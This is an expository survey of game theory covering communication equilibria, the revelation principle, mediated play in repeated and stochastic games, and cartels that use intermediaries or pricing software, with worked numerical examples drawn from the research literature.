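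Suppose player 1 knows which of two roads is faster, and player 2 must choose one without knowing. Each road is equally likely to be faster, and both players get a payoff of 1 if player 2 picks the faster road. In an EFCE, the mediator chooses player 2's recommendation without knowing which road is faster, so player 2 picks the right one only half the time. In a communication equilibrium, player 1 tells the mediator which road is faster and the mediator tells player 2, so player 2 always picks the right one.

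For the opposite case, suppose player 2 chooses heads or tails and gets nothing either way. Player 1 privately learns whether they win 1 by matching player 2 or by differing, and then also chooses heads or tails. The mediator tosses a coin to decide player 2's move. It puts the same move in the envelope player 1 opens if they need to match, and the result of an unrelated toss in the envelope player 1 opens if they need to differ. Player 1 has no reason to disobey either recommendation. The result is an EFCE in which player 1 always wins when they need to match and wins half the time when they need to differ.

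No communication equilibrium has this outcome. If player 1 needs to differ, they could claim that they need to match, hear player 2's move and do the opposite, which would always win. Lying and then obeying would always lose, and telling the truth and then disobeying would still win only half the time. A communication equilibrium has to deter *double deviations*, which combine lying with disobeying, as well as either one alone. An autonomous device can't produce the outcome either, because its message covers both of player 1's possible situations, and player 1 can read the part meant for the situation they aren't in.

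In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2022) describe the mediator in an EFCE as having *imperfect recall*. In the example with the roads, a mediator who watched player 1 open an envelope would know which road was faster, but would have to advise player 2 as if it had forgotten. Zhang and Sandholm argue that real intermediaries, such as ridesharing companies, remember what people tell them. They conclude that many applications that economists and computer scientists use to motivate correlated equilibrium should instead be modelled with communication equilibrium, or with a variant in which players can prove some of what they know.

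Memory also makes the mediator's problem easier to solve. Finding the best normal-form correlated equilibrium or EFCE of a game with several stages is NP-hard in general, though von Stengel and Forges showed that a polynomial number of constraints describes the EFCEs of a two-player game without chance moves. Zhang and Sandholm proved that a computer can find the best communication equilibrium in polynomial time. They model the mediator as an extra player and attribute the difficulty of finding the best equilibrium of the other two kinds to that player's imperfect recall.

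### The revelation principle

A mediator who can exchange messages with the players could use any number of rounds and any code, but the *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to consider all these possibilities. Any equilibrium outcome of any communication system is also an equilibrium outcome of *direct communication*, in which players report what they have seen and done and the mediator replies only with recommended actions. In that equilibrium, all players report truthfully and follow the recommendations. This extends the earlier argument, that a mediator who names actions can replace any correlation device, to games with several stages.

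Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, credit the multistage version for Nash equilibrium to Forges, who published it in 1986, and explain its proof as follows:

1. Take an equilibrium of any communication system, and give each player a personal assistant. The player tells the assistant what they have seen, the assistant exchanges messages with the system as the player's equilibrium strategy requires, and then the assistant tells the player what to do.
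2. The player controls the assistant, so has nothing to gain by lying to it or ignoring its advice.
3. Merge all the assistants and the original system into one mediator. The players can no longer change how their assistants behave, so they have fewer ways to deviate than before. Honesty and obedience are therefore still best.

A Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that nobody would want to carry out, as in Bárány's protocol. Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) therefore defined a *sequential communication equilibrium*, in which no player could ever expect to gain by lying or disobeying, even after events that should never happen in equilibrium.

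Myerson proved that a communication equilibrium meets this stronger requirement exactly when it never uses *codominated* actions. Roughly, an action is codominated if no belief could justify it, given what the player has seen and the assumption that nobody will take a codominated action later. The theorem lets us check threats without working out what everyone would believe after every unexpected move.

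### The free pass

Economists more often use sequential equilibrium, the requirement that Ben-Porath placed on conversations without a mediator. It derives players' beliefs after a surprise by supposing that everybody makes mistakes with a tiny probability, and then letting that probability shrink to zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the revelation principle can fail for sequential equilibrium. Their example has two players and a mediator who also makes a move:

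1. Player 1 chooses A, B or C, and then privately sees a signal, n or p, with equal probability.
2. The mediator chooses A or B.
3. Player 2 learns only whether the mediator's letter differs from player 1's, and decides whether to punish player 1.

Player 1 gains 1 if the letters differ, loses 1 if player 2 punishes, and loses 3 by choosing C. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, or nothing if player 1 chose C and saw p.

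The aim is for player 1 and the mediator to choose the same letter, A or B with equal probability, and for player 2 not to punish. The mediator tells player 1 a letter, chooses the same one, and tells player 2 to punish if the letters differ. If player 1 chose the other letter, they would gain 1 and then lose it to the punishment, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

In a sequential equilibrium, player 2 must also be willing to punish when the letters do differ. This requires player 2 to be certain that player 1 chose C and saw p, which is impossible with direct communication. The mediator never recommends C, because player 1 would not obey, so player 1 can choose C only by mistake. After that mistake, player 1 will report whatever makes punishment least likely, whichever signal they saw. Punishment is just as likely after n as after p, so player 2 thinks there is at most an even chance of p and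 will not punish.

Sugaya and Wolitzky solve the problem by adding a message, a "free pass", in which the mediator promises player 1 that player 2 will almost certainly not punish, whatever player 1 reports. With a free pass, player 1 has no reason to lie. When the mediator tells player 2 to punish, player 2 can now explain it by three mistakes: the mediator gave player 1 a free pass, player 1 chose C and honestly reported C and p, and the mediator then broke its promise. If each mistake has probability 1/k, all three occur together with probability of order 1/k³. Sugaya and Wolitzky set the probability that player 1 disobeys an ordinary recommendation at order 1/k⁴. As k grows, player 2 therefore becomes certain that player 1 had a free pass, chose C and saw p, and is willing to punish. In equilibrium the mediator never sends a free pass.

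Despite this failure, a researcher can still find which outcomes are possible by deleting the codominated actions and then considering only direct communication. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that players can achieve an outcome in sequential equilibrium, with some communication system, exactly when direct communication can achieve it in a Nash equilibrium without codominated actions. The players may need one extra message to carry out the plan, but they never need more than one. The result assumes that the mediator, like the players, can make mistakes.

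The revelation principle still holds for sequential equilibrium in games with only one player, games where players report information but take no actions, and finitely repeated games where everyone knows the payoffs.

### A mediator who already knows everything

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris proposed the *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, in which the mediator already knows the true state of the world and everything the players know, and so doesn't have to ask them for information. The mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and the only requirement is that the players are willing to obey.

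Suppose a toll road is faster than the free road on 40% of days. A driver who doesn't know which road is faster gets a payoff of 1 for picking the faster one. The mediator knows which is faster and wants as much traffic as possible on the toll road. It can recommend the toll road whenever it is faster and on two thirds of the other days. The recommendation is right on 40% of all days and wrong on another 40%, so a driver who hears it thinks there is an even chance that the toll road is faster and has no reason to disobey. The driver therefore takes the toll road on 80% of days. If the mediator recommended it any more often, the driver would do better to ignore the advice.

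Now suppose the mediator has to learn about the traffic from the owner of the toll road, who wants drivers to use it every day. The owner will make whatever report brings in the most drivers, regardless of which road is faster. The mediator therefore learns nothing, and the driver always takes the free road, which is faster on 60% of days.

Forges and Ray note that Bergemann and Morris treat this well-informed mediator as a metaphor. The mediator's knowledge stands in for any extra information that the players might have, so the Bayes correlated equilibria are all the outcomes that could arise from some such information. A researcher who doesn't know what the driver has heard about the traffic can still conclude that a driver with these payoffs takes the toll road at most 80% of the time. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, extend the definition to games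 with several stages, in which the players can receive extra signals as they play.

### When competitors cannot share what they know

How much a mediator loses by having to ask players for their private information depends on who would want to lie. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, give an exact answer for a class of games with quadratic payoffs, in which the players' private information is independent and each player wants to choose a higher action when the others do. In their main application, firms sell similar products and charge more when their rivals do. Each firm reports its private information to a mediator, which then recommends a price to that firm.

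If the firms' private information is about their costs, the mediator can't pass on any of it. The only communication equilibrium is the outcome without communication, whatever the distribution of costs. A high-cost firm charges a high price, so if the mediator used the firms' reports at all, a report of high costs would lead rivals to expect a high price and raise their own. A low-cost firm earns more on each extra sale, so it gains more when its rivals charge more. Low-cost firms would therefore have the strongest incentive to claim high costs. Dai and Merotto show that even payments that depend on the reports would not solve this problem.

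Private information about demand is different, because firms with high demand both want to charge more and gain the most when rivals charge high prices. For example, suppose two firms produce at no cost, and a firm with demand level θ and price a sells θ − a/2 + b/4 units when its rival charges b. Its best price is θ plus a quarter of the average price it expects its rival to charge, and its expected profit at that price is half the price squared.

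Both firms still want their rival to charge more, so a firm with low demand is tempted to report high demand. The mediator can offset this temptation by giving better information to a firm that reports low demand. Suppose the rival is equally likely to charge 8 or 16. If a firm learns which price the rival will charge, it can raise or lower its own price by 1 in response, which increases its average profit by 1/2 whatever its own demand. A fall of 1 in the rival's average price reduces a firm's average profit by about a quarter of the firm's own price. Low-demand firms lose the least because they charge less, so they are the easiest to persuade to accept lower rival prices in return for information.

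Dai and Merotto's mediator asks each firm only whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If every firm reports low demand, the mediator sometimes announces this. Otherwise it sends a neutral message. A firm that reports low demand therefore sometimes learns that its rivals will charge low prices too, while a firm that reports high demand learns nothing.

With these two firms, a mediator can pass on some information if and only if the lowest possible demand level is less than a fifth of the average. If the average is 10, the lowest must be below 2. If each unit also costs 4 to produce, the limit rises to 2.8, because thinner margins make it less tempting for a firm to push up its rival's price. This assumes demand is never so low that a firm would price below cost.

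The firms could not achieve this through public announcements. A firm's public message affects what its rivals charge but not what it learns from their simultaneous messages, so every firm would send whichever message led to the highest prices. The mediator helps because it can reward a firm for its report by giving it information.

In Dai and Merotto's games, any communication equilibrium leaves every type of player at least as well off as no communication would. But the players' highest total payoff is strictly lower than with an all-knowing mediator, unless sharing nothing is already best for them. With private costs, sharing nothing maximizes total profits, so the firms lose nothing by being unable to share. The truth-telling problem can hurt them more when their private information affects both demand and costs. Suppose each firm privately knows its product's quality, and one more unit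 of quality raises its demand level by w and its unit cost by 1 − w. If w is between 1/11 and 1/3, sharing would raise total profits for two firms as sensitive to each other's prices as those above, but it is impossible.

Firms can avoid the problem by deciding whether to give a mediator access to their data before they learn their own costs or demand. They can then reach the same total profit as with an all-knowing mediator. Dai and Merotto were partly interested in pricing software such as RealPage's, which combined non-public data from competing landlords to recommend rents. The limits they found apply only when the software cannot verify what each firm chooses to report.

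## Repeated games: linked punishments and hidden instructions

In a one-shot game, a mediator can recommend only actions that each player is willing to take for the immediate payoff. In a repeated game, players also have future payoffs to lose, which can make them cooperate without a mediator. A mediator can still help, mainly by correlating the actions of players who are punishing someone and by hiding each player's instructions from the others.

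### What repetition achieves on its own

In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same one-shot game round after round. They value a payoff t rounds ahead at δᵗ times the same payoff today, where the *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1. Patient players have a δ close to 1.

Suppose the drivers play Chicken every morning, see each other's moves and plan always to yield. If one ever dares, the other will dare every morning from then on, and the first will have to yield. A driver who dares gains 1 once and then loses 2 every morning, getting 1 instead of 3. The plan therefore works if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. The drivers' total is 6 every morning, more than the 16/3 that a mediator could achieve in the one-shot game.

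Repetition can also make the shared coin work in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma. The coin failed in one round because the player assigned to cooperate gains 1 by defecting. If disobeying once leads to mutual defection forever, defecting also lowers that player's average payoff in every later round from 3 to 1, so the player obeys if δ is at least 1/3.

The *folk theorem* generalises these examples. In the form that Hillas and Liu (1995), in *Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, describe, patient players who see all past moves can sustain any average payoffs that the payoff table makes possible, as long as nobody gets less than their punishment level, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold them. (With discounting, the usual versions require strictly more.)

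A mediator adds little to a repeated game with only two players. They can average any outcomes in the payoff table by flipping a public coin or taking turns, and if one deviates, the other has nobody to coordinate the punishment with.

### Impatience and a known end

Private recommendations still help two impatient players. If δ is 1/5, the drivers will not follow a public signal for both to yield. A driver who dares gains 1 now, and even if punishment cut every later payoff from 4, the best in the table, to 1, the loss would be only 3 × (1/5)/(4/5) = 0.75 in today's terms.

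Suppose instead that a mediator recommends mutual yielding half the time, each lone-daring outcome a quarter of the time, and permanent punishment after any disobedience. A driver told to yield thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other will yield, so daring gains 1/3 on average. But disobeying also lowers the driver's average payoff from 2.75 to 1 on every later morning, a loss worth about 0.44 today. The loss exceeds the gain, so the driver obeys, and the two drivers' average payoffs total 5.5 each morning. Without the threat of punishment, the mediator could recommend mutual yielding at most a third of the time.

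A known last round limits what threats can achieve. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, nobody has a reason to cooperate, whatever the mediator recommends. Players therefore cannot be rewarded in the last round for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Chicken is different because it has several equilibria. If the drivers play twice and do not discount, they can both yield on the first morning and use the mediator's three-way plan on the second, which is worth 8/3 to each. A driver who dares on the first morning gains 1, but then gets 1 instead of 8/3 on the second.

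### Linking the punishers

With three or more players, the punishers can punish more severely if a mediator links their actions. Suppose players 1 and 2 are punishing player 3. Each punisher chooses 0 or 1, and player 3 guesses whether they chose "both 0", "both 1" or "different", earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

| How players 1 and 2 choose | Both 0 | Both 1 | Different | Player 3 earns |
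|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fair coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Separately, 1 with probability 2/3 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| A linked device | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Punishers who randomise independently cannot get below 4/9, because one of the three guesses is always right at least that often. Let p and q be their probabilities of choosing 1, and let m be the average of p and q. They choose differently with probability D = p + q − 2pq = 2m − 2pq. Since pq is at most m², D is at least 2m(1 − m). If D is below 4/9, m must therefore be above 2/3 or below 1/3. If m is above 2/3, both choose 1 with probability pq = m − D/2, which is more than 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9. If m is below 1/3, both choose 0 with probability above 4/9, by the same argument.

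A device that privately tells players 1 and 2 what to choose can make the three cases equally likely, which holds player 3 to 1/3. Player 3 cannot be held any lower, because three probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 1/3.

The device works only if player 3 cannot see its signals. If player 3 knows all the information that players 1 and 2 share, any randomness left in their choices is independent, and player 3 can again earn at least 4/9. If the signal also fully determines their choices, player 3 earns 1 every time. For the same reason, players 1 and 2 cannot use the history of play to link their choices when player 3 has also seen it.

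The lower punishment level allows plans that give player 3 an average between 1/3 and 4/9, which no threat could otherwise support. It also makes other plans easier to enforce. If player 3 expects 1/2 per round, linked punishment lowers that payoff by 1/6 per round instead of 1/18, so it can deter deviations that gain three times as much at the same discount factor.

The mediator need not stay for the whole game, because before the first round it can give players 1 and 2 a long secret list of linked choices to use if player 3 deviates. More generally, Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, proved that if everyone sees all the moves and the punishment levels never change, signals at every stage achieve no more than signals sent before play.

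But the punishers may not want to punish, since it can hurt them too. A mediator who stays throughout the game can solve this by not telling them that they are punishing anyone. *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2017) describes a mediator who usually recommends the planned actions but occasionally recommends a random combination, so that any other combination could come up. If a player disobeys, the mediator starts telling the others to hold that player to the punishment level. The others saw the deviator's move, but as far as they know the mediator recommended it, and their own new instructions could also be random, so they have no reason to think that anyone has disobeyed.

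For three or more players, folk theorems with credible threats usually assume, roughly, that each player's payoff can be raised or lowered separately, so that punishers can be rewarded without also rewarding the player they punish. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2013) proved in *Perfect Versus Imperfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* that this assumption is unnecessary when there is a mediator and everyone sees past actions.

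### When players cannot see everything

Threats cannot deter deviations that nobody notices. Lehrer's *Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions* (1992) studies what two very patient players can achieve when each gets only a signal about the other's move.

A player can replace action a with action b undetectably if two conditions hold. First, the other player must get the same signal from a and b, whatever the other player does. Second, the player must learn at least as much about the other's move from b as from a. The second condition matters because the other player can ask questions. For example, a guard who sleeps through a shift may look just like one who patrols, but won't know the answer if asked which window was open.

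As Hillas and Liu explain, Lehrer studied the case where each player has some way of sending the other a signal. He found that the correlated equilibrium payoffs are those that give each player at least the punishment level and come from a plan in which no undetectable replacement is profitable. The plan therefore has to satisfy the obedience conditions only for deviations that the other player cannot detect.

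The folk theorem and the one-shot correlated equilibrium are the two extremes. If the drivers see everything, they can both yield every morning for a total of 6. If they never learn anything about each other's moves, not even from a crash, they can't detect any deviation, and their best total is 16/3 again.

Random signals give players more ways to hide their actions. Suppose an action leads to a good result half the time. A player could mimic it by tossing a coin to choose between an action that always leads to a good result and one that never does, even though neither action alone would match its results. Hillas and Liu extended Lehrer's theorem to cover such mixtures.

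Imperfect observation can also give players the correlation they need. *Internal correlation in repeated games* (1992) considers two very patient players who, depending on their moves, either both learn exactly what happened or both learn nothing. If at least one pair of moves is revealed, they can achieve every correlated equilibrium payoff in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

With three or more players, everyone may know that somebody cheated without knowing who. Renault and Tomala (2004), in *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, give an example in which players 1 and 2 each comply or cheat, and player 3 watches or punishes. While player 3 watches, players 1 and 2 each get 0 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other gets 0. Player 3 can tell when exactly one of them has cheated, but not which one. One of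 player 3's two punishments gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 a payoff of 1, and the other does the reverse.

Player 3 can hold either suspect to a payoff of 0, but not both at once. A mediator therefore cannot get both suspects to comply forever with a plan that gives each of them 0. It can sustain a plan that gives each of them 1/2 by responding to any suspicious report with the two punishments in equal proportion, which also gives each suspect 1/2.

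The combined payoff of players 1 and 2 can never be below 1. Suppose one of them secretly tosses a coin every round to decide whether to cheat. Player 3's reports have the same probabilities whichever of the two does this, so the mediator must respond in the same way. In every round, whether player 3 is watching or punishing, the payoff player 1 would get as the cheat plus the payoff player 2 would get as the cheat is at least 1. So if the plan gave them less than 1 in total, one of them would gain by cheating.

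Renault and Tomala proved that this requirement of *joint rationality*, together with Lehrer's condition on undetectable deviations, determines what a mediator can achieve among very patient players. Their mediator collects reports, as in a communication equilibrium. Aoyagi (2005) also proved a folk theorem with such a mediator, for games in which the other players' signals together reveal each player's action almost perfectly.

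### A secret test

A mediator can arrange tests as well as wait for suspicious reports. *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006) gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and wants Bob to count the till each night. Ann sometimes secretly removes money. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch when she took money and no mismatch when she didn't, so he has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

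The same idea can make partners work when they see only their joint result. David Rahman applies it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in his 2014 working paper *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree*. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Suppose a good result has probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.75 if one does and 0.5 if neither does.

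The obvious scheme is to punish both players after a bad result. A player who defects gains 1 and raises the probability of a bad result by 0.15, so the punishment must lower each player's payoff by at least 1/0.15, or about 6.67. A tenth of results are bad even when both players cooperate, so the punishments lower each player's average payoff by about 0.67 per round, to about 0.33, however patient the players are.

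A mediator can do much better with the following scheme:

1. Each round, it privately tells each player to cooperate with probability 0.9 and to defect with probability 0.1, independently of the other.
2. After the result, it announces what it told them.
3. If it told exactly one player to defect, that player was the tester. After a good result, the tester gives up future payoffs worth 20 today to the other player. After a bad result, the other player gives up the same amount to the tester.

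A player told to cooperate gains 1 in the current round by defecting, whatever the other does. But there is a 0.1 chance that the other player is a tester. In that case, defecting lowers the chance of a good result by 0.25, and a bad result leaves the player 40 worse off than a good one. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.25 × 40 = 1, which cancels the gain. With a transfer slightly above 20, the player strictly prefers to obey. A tester also prefers to obey, since cooperating would lower the tester's payoff by 1 immediately and make it more likely that the tester has to pay the transfer.

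Each player now averages 0.9 instead of 0.33. Punishments only transfer payoff from one player to the other, so they don't reduce the total. The only loss comes from the occasional defection, and the mediator can reduce it by testing less often and using larger transfers. The players must be patient enough for future payoffs to cover these transfers. If δ is 0.999, a transfer of 20 changes each player's later payoffs by only about 0.02 per round.

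The test works because a bad result counts against the player being tested and in favour of the tester, who could only have made it less likely by disobeying. *Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) identified the general requirement that, for any profitable deviation, the group must have some way of behaving that makes it possible to identify somebody as statistically innocent.

Sometimes there is no such behaviour. Suppose good results are likely when the players do the same thing and unlikely when they do different things. If a tester cooperates, the odds change in exactly the same way as if the tested player defects, so a surprising result can't show that either of them is innocent. In Rahman's solution, the mediator keeps the recommendations secret for a block of many rounds and punishes only at the end. It still has to punish players who may be innocent, but it can judge them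 on much more evidence.

Secret tests are vulnerable to leaks. Obara and Rahman discuss a monitor who must report whether a worker has followed secret instructions to work or shirk. If the worker reveals the instructions, the monitor can give the right report without monitoring and the worker doesn't need to work, at the expense of whoever is paying them.

### When hiding the past helps

Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2017 paper shows that in two-player games with patient enough players, a mediator who can see everything does best when the players can see everything too. Patient enough means that some feasible pair of payoffs would keep both players obedient in every situation if disobedience led to the punishment level. The best payoffs with a mediator and full observation are then an upper limit on what the players can achieve with any private signals about each other's moves, so an outsider who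 doesn't know what the players observe can still work out how well they could do. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (2018) gives a limit for any number of players, though it is not always tight.

With impatient players, full observation can be harmful. In the 2017 paper's counterexample, δ is 1/6, and only one outcome has a total payoff above 3. It gives each player 2, but player 1 could get 3 by deviating. To deter this deviation, the next round must give player 1 a payoff of 6 and player 2 a payoff of −3 with probability above 3/5. Player 2 will not comply after seeing the first round, because switching actions would give player 2 a payoff of 3 instead of −3.

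Now suppose player 1 cooperates only a third of the time, and player 2 gets an imperfect signal of what player 1 did. Player 2 is always told to play M after player 1 cooperates, and is told to play M half the time after player 1 deviates. When player 2 is told to play M, player 1 is equally likely to have cooperated or deviated, since 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 × 1/2. Playing M lowers player 2's payoff if player 1 cooperated and raises it by the same amount if player 1 deviated, so player 2 is willing to play it. Player 1 therefore gets the promised reward whenever it cooperates. In this game, the condition for full observation to be best holds only when δ is at least 19/25.

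### Cartels that keep secrets from themselves

Cartels have a reason to use mediators, since firms cannot ask a court to enforce a price-fixing agreement. Rahman cites a review of 22 European Commission decisions on industrial cartels from 2000 to 2005, which found that at least half involved trade associations or other third parties. In one case, a firm reported its citric acid sales to a trade association every month, and Swiss accountants audited the figures every year.

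In 2007, Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz argued that firms cannot collude when they can adjust their output very quickly and see only noisy prices. If rounds become a hundred times shorter, the benefit of colluding for one round falls a hundredfold, but the cost of punishing everyone after suspicious prices falls only tenfold. Their argument covers only firms that act on public information without a mediator. Rahman's *The Power of Communication* (2014) showed that a mediator can restore collusion through secret tests and infrequent coordination. A firm that seems to cheat and goes unpunished may therefore be following the mediator's instructions, although lawyers for accused firms often cite such episodes as proof that a cartel was ineffective.

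Some cartels have kept information from their own members. In the graphite cartel, firms passed round a calculator and each secretly added its sales, so that each saw only the total. Members of other cartels sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. This secrecy is puzzling if transparency helps firms catch cheats.

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) explains how sharing information can make a cartel harder to sustain when its members agree to stay out of each other's home markets. A firm can easily notice an intruder at home without knowing its rivals' sales, but that knowledge would help it choose when to invade. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be charging 3 or 4 for a single unit that the invader can supply for 1. If the invader doesn't know the rival's price, it does best by charging just under 3, for a certain profit of about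 2. If it knows the price, it averages about 2.5. Sharing the information therefore makes cheating more tempting, and the firms must be more patient to sustain the agreement.

The result assumes that firms can always detect an intruder and don't need their rivals' data to set their own prices. If either assumption fails, an intermediate amount of information can be best. Sugaya and Wolitzky found several cartels that fit the theory, but only weak statistical evidence that cartels that divide markets are more likely to hide data.

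Privacy can help even when costs and demand never change. In another of their examples, firm 1 must sometimes charge a low price to keep firm 2 out, and is willing to do so only if it can charge a high price in the next round. If firm 2 sees the low price, it knows a high price comes next and can invade then. A mediator can have firm 1 alternate between high and low prices without telling firm 2 which rounds have which price. The proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, a range chosen to keep it simple. However, one firm can be much more patient if the markets differ in size.

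Transparency can also help a cartel. Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mediated Collusion*, study intermediaries that recommend bids in procurement auctions and can penalise bidders who disobey. The cartel's maximum profit is higher when the auctioneer reveals more about the bids.

Pricing software has renewed interest in these questions. Sugaya and Wolitzky's January 2026 paper, *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, considers software that observes current demand and controls what competing firms learn about it. The software's messages are public, so they cannot correlate the firms' actions privately, but the software can withhold information from all of them. A firm that slightly undercuts its rivals takes the whole market, which is most tempting when demand is high. The most profitable policy reveals the exact level of demand when it is below a cutoff and otherwise reveals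 only that it is above.

For example, suppose production is free, customers buy s − p units at price p, and s is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 12. A monopolist who knew s would charge s/2. If the cutoff is 8, firms that hear "above 8" expect s to be 10 on average and charge 5. When s is 9, this is more than the 4.5 that the monopolist would charge. If the firms could see demand, they would have to cut prices in booms to remove the temptation to undercut each other, so hiding demand makes buyers worse off. The policy depends on the firms being uncertain about total demand. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 2025 paper by Joseph Harrington and Juan Ortner in which demand varies between firms but not in total, and the software does best by revealing everything.

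## Correlated equilibria in stochastic games

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table every round. In a *stochastic game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, their actions also affect which table they face next. Neyman's *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) gives the example of climate policy. Cutting emissions reduces a country's payoff today but lowers the chance of moving to a persistently worse climate, and each country's best choice depends on what the others do.

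The game's *states* are the situations it can be in, such as the possible climates. In state s the players simultaneously choose an action profile a, player i receives rᵢ(s, a), and the next state is s′ with *transition probability* q(s′ | s, a). Everybody sees the current state and all past actions. A state is *absorbing* if the game never leaves it.

Players may discount future payoffs, as in a repeated game, or care about their average payoff over a very long time. A list of payoffs, one for each player, is a *long-run equilibrium payoff* if, for any small ε > 0, there is a single strategy profile that gives payoffs within ε of the list in every sufficiently long game, and from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Because the same profile works for all these games, the players don't need to know exactly when the game will end.

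A *stationary* strategy depends only on the current state, while a *history-dependent* strategy can use everything that has happened. A zero-sum game called the Big Match shows how much memory can matter. Every day player 2 picks 0 or 1 and player 1 guesses the pick, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. But the first time player 1 guesses 1, that day's payoff repeats forever. If player 1 guesses 1 with the same positive probability every day, player 2 can always pick 0, and player 1 eventually gets stuck with 0. If player 1 never guesses 1, player 2 can always pick 1, and player 1 gets 0 every day. So no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0 in the long run. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can secure an average payoff arbitrarily close to 1/2 by adjusting the chance of guessing 1 to player 2's past picks.

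### Existence with three or more players

Finite discounted stochastic games always have a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, so existence doesn't require a mediator. Existence is much harder to prove for long-run payoffs. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game has a long-run equilibrium payoff. Neyman describes the question for three or more players as still open.

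*Quitting games* are simple stochastic games that retain some of the difficulty of the general case. In every round each player continues or quits, and the game ends as soon as anybody quits. *Correlated Equilibrium, Public Signalling and Absorbing Games* (Solan and Vohra, 1999) discusses a three-player example from a 1997 paper by János Flesch and colleagues.

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
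|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Only 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game is symmetric under rotation of the players, but Flesch and colleagues proved that it has no long-run equilibrium in which all players get the same payoff. In the equilibrium they found, the players take turns quitting with probability 1/2, and their payoffs are 1, 2 and 1.

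A mediator can treat the three players equally by choosing one at random to quit in the first round and telling the other two never to quit. Before the choice is made, each player expects a payoff of 4/3. The chosen player gets 1 by quitting and 0 by never quitting. A player who was not chosen doesn't know which of the other two will quit, so expects 1.5 from continuing and 0.5 from quitting in the first round.

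This works because the players get nothing if the game never ends. Suppose instead that players 1 and 2 get 2 in every round in which everybody continues. If the mediator chooses player 1, player 1 would rather continue forever than quit. Player 2 can prevent this by threatening to quit, which would leave player 1 with 0, but the mediator has to arrange the threat without revealing who was chosen. If it told only player 2 to be ready to quit, player 3 could infer from having no task that player 1 had been chosen. Player 3 would then get 0 by waiting, and so would quit at once.

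Solan and Vohra's solution is to give everybody a quitting date. With a million rounds for each phase, for example, it works like this:

1. The chosen player gets a random date in the first million rounds.
2. That player's punisher gets a random date in the second million.
3. The remaining player gets a date between 1 and 100 rounds after the punisher's.

A player with a late date almost never learns anything useful from it, since the punisher's date and the remaining player's look nearly the same. The chosen player knows that punishment is coming but can't guess when, so does best to quit on time. The payoffs from the waiting rounds become negligible in a long enough game.

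Solan and Vohra proved that every *absorbing game*, a stochastic game with only one non-absorbing state, has a long-run correlated equilibrium in which the mediator sends all its instructions before play. In *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2002), Solan and Vieille proved that general stochastic games with any number of players have a long-run equilibrium payoff if the players have an autonomous device, which sends new private signals every round without observing play.

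The first step of the argument is to find a correlated plan that no player would gain more than a tiny amount by leaving, if the others noticed every deviation at once and punished it forever. The second is to build a device that makes deviations this easy to notice. Without a device, if a plan requires a player to quit with probability 1/1,000 each round, someone who never intends to quit looks the same for a long time as someone who is following the plan. A device can do the randomising itself, tell the player "quit" or "continue", and reveal that instruction to everybody one round later.

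### Immediate detection and punishment

Solan showed that this kind of device achieves everything that any mediator could. Let vᵢ(s) be player i's punishment level when play starts from state s and the other players can link their actions. It depends on the state, so the value of a threat changes as the game moves. A plan survives immediate punishment if, for every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

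E[payoff from following the plan | aᵢ] ≥ E[vᵢ(s′) | aᵢ, bᵢ],

where s′ is the next state if player i plays bᵢ and the others obey. This version is for long-run payoffs, where what a player gains in the round of the deviation doesn't count. Solan allows violations that are small on average and then lets them shrink to zero. The theorem is that the payoffs from such plans are exactly the equilibrium payoffs with an autonomous device.

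Every equilibrium payoff passes the test. Suppose a player could gain by deviating from the plan produced by an equilibrium with any device, even when punishment is immediate and as severe as possible. The same player could then gain by deviating in the equilibrium itself, where punishment might be slower or milder, which contradicts its being an equilibrium.

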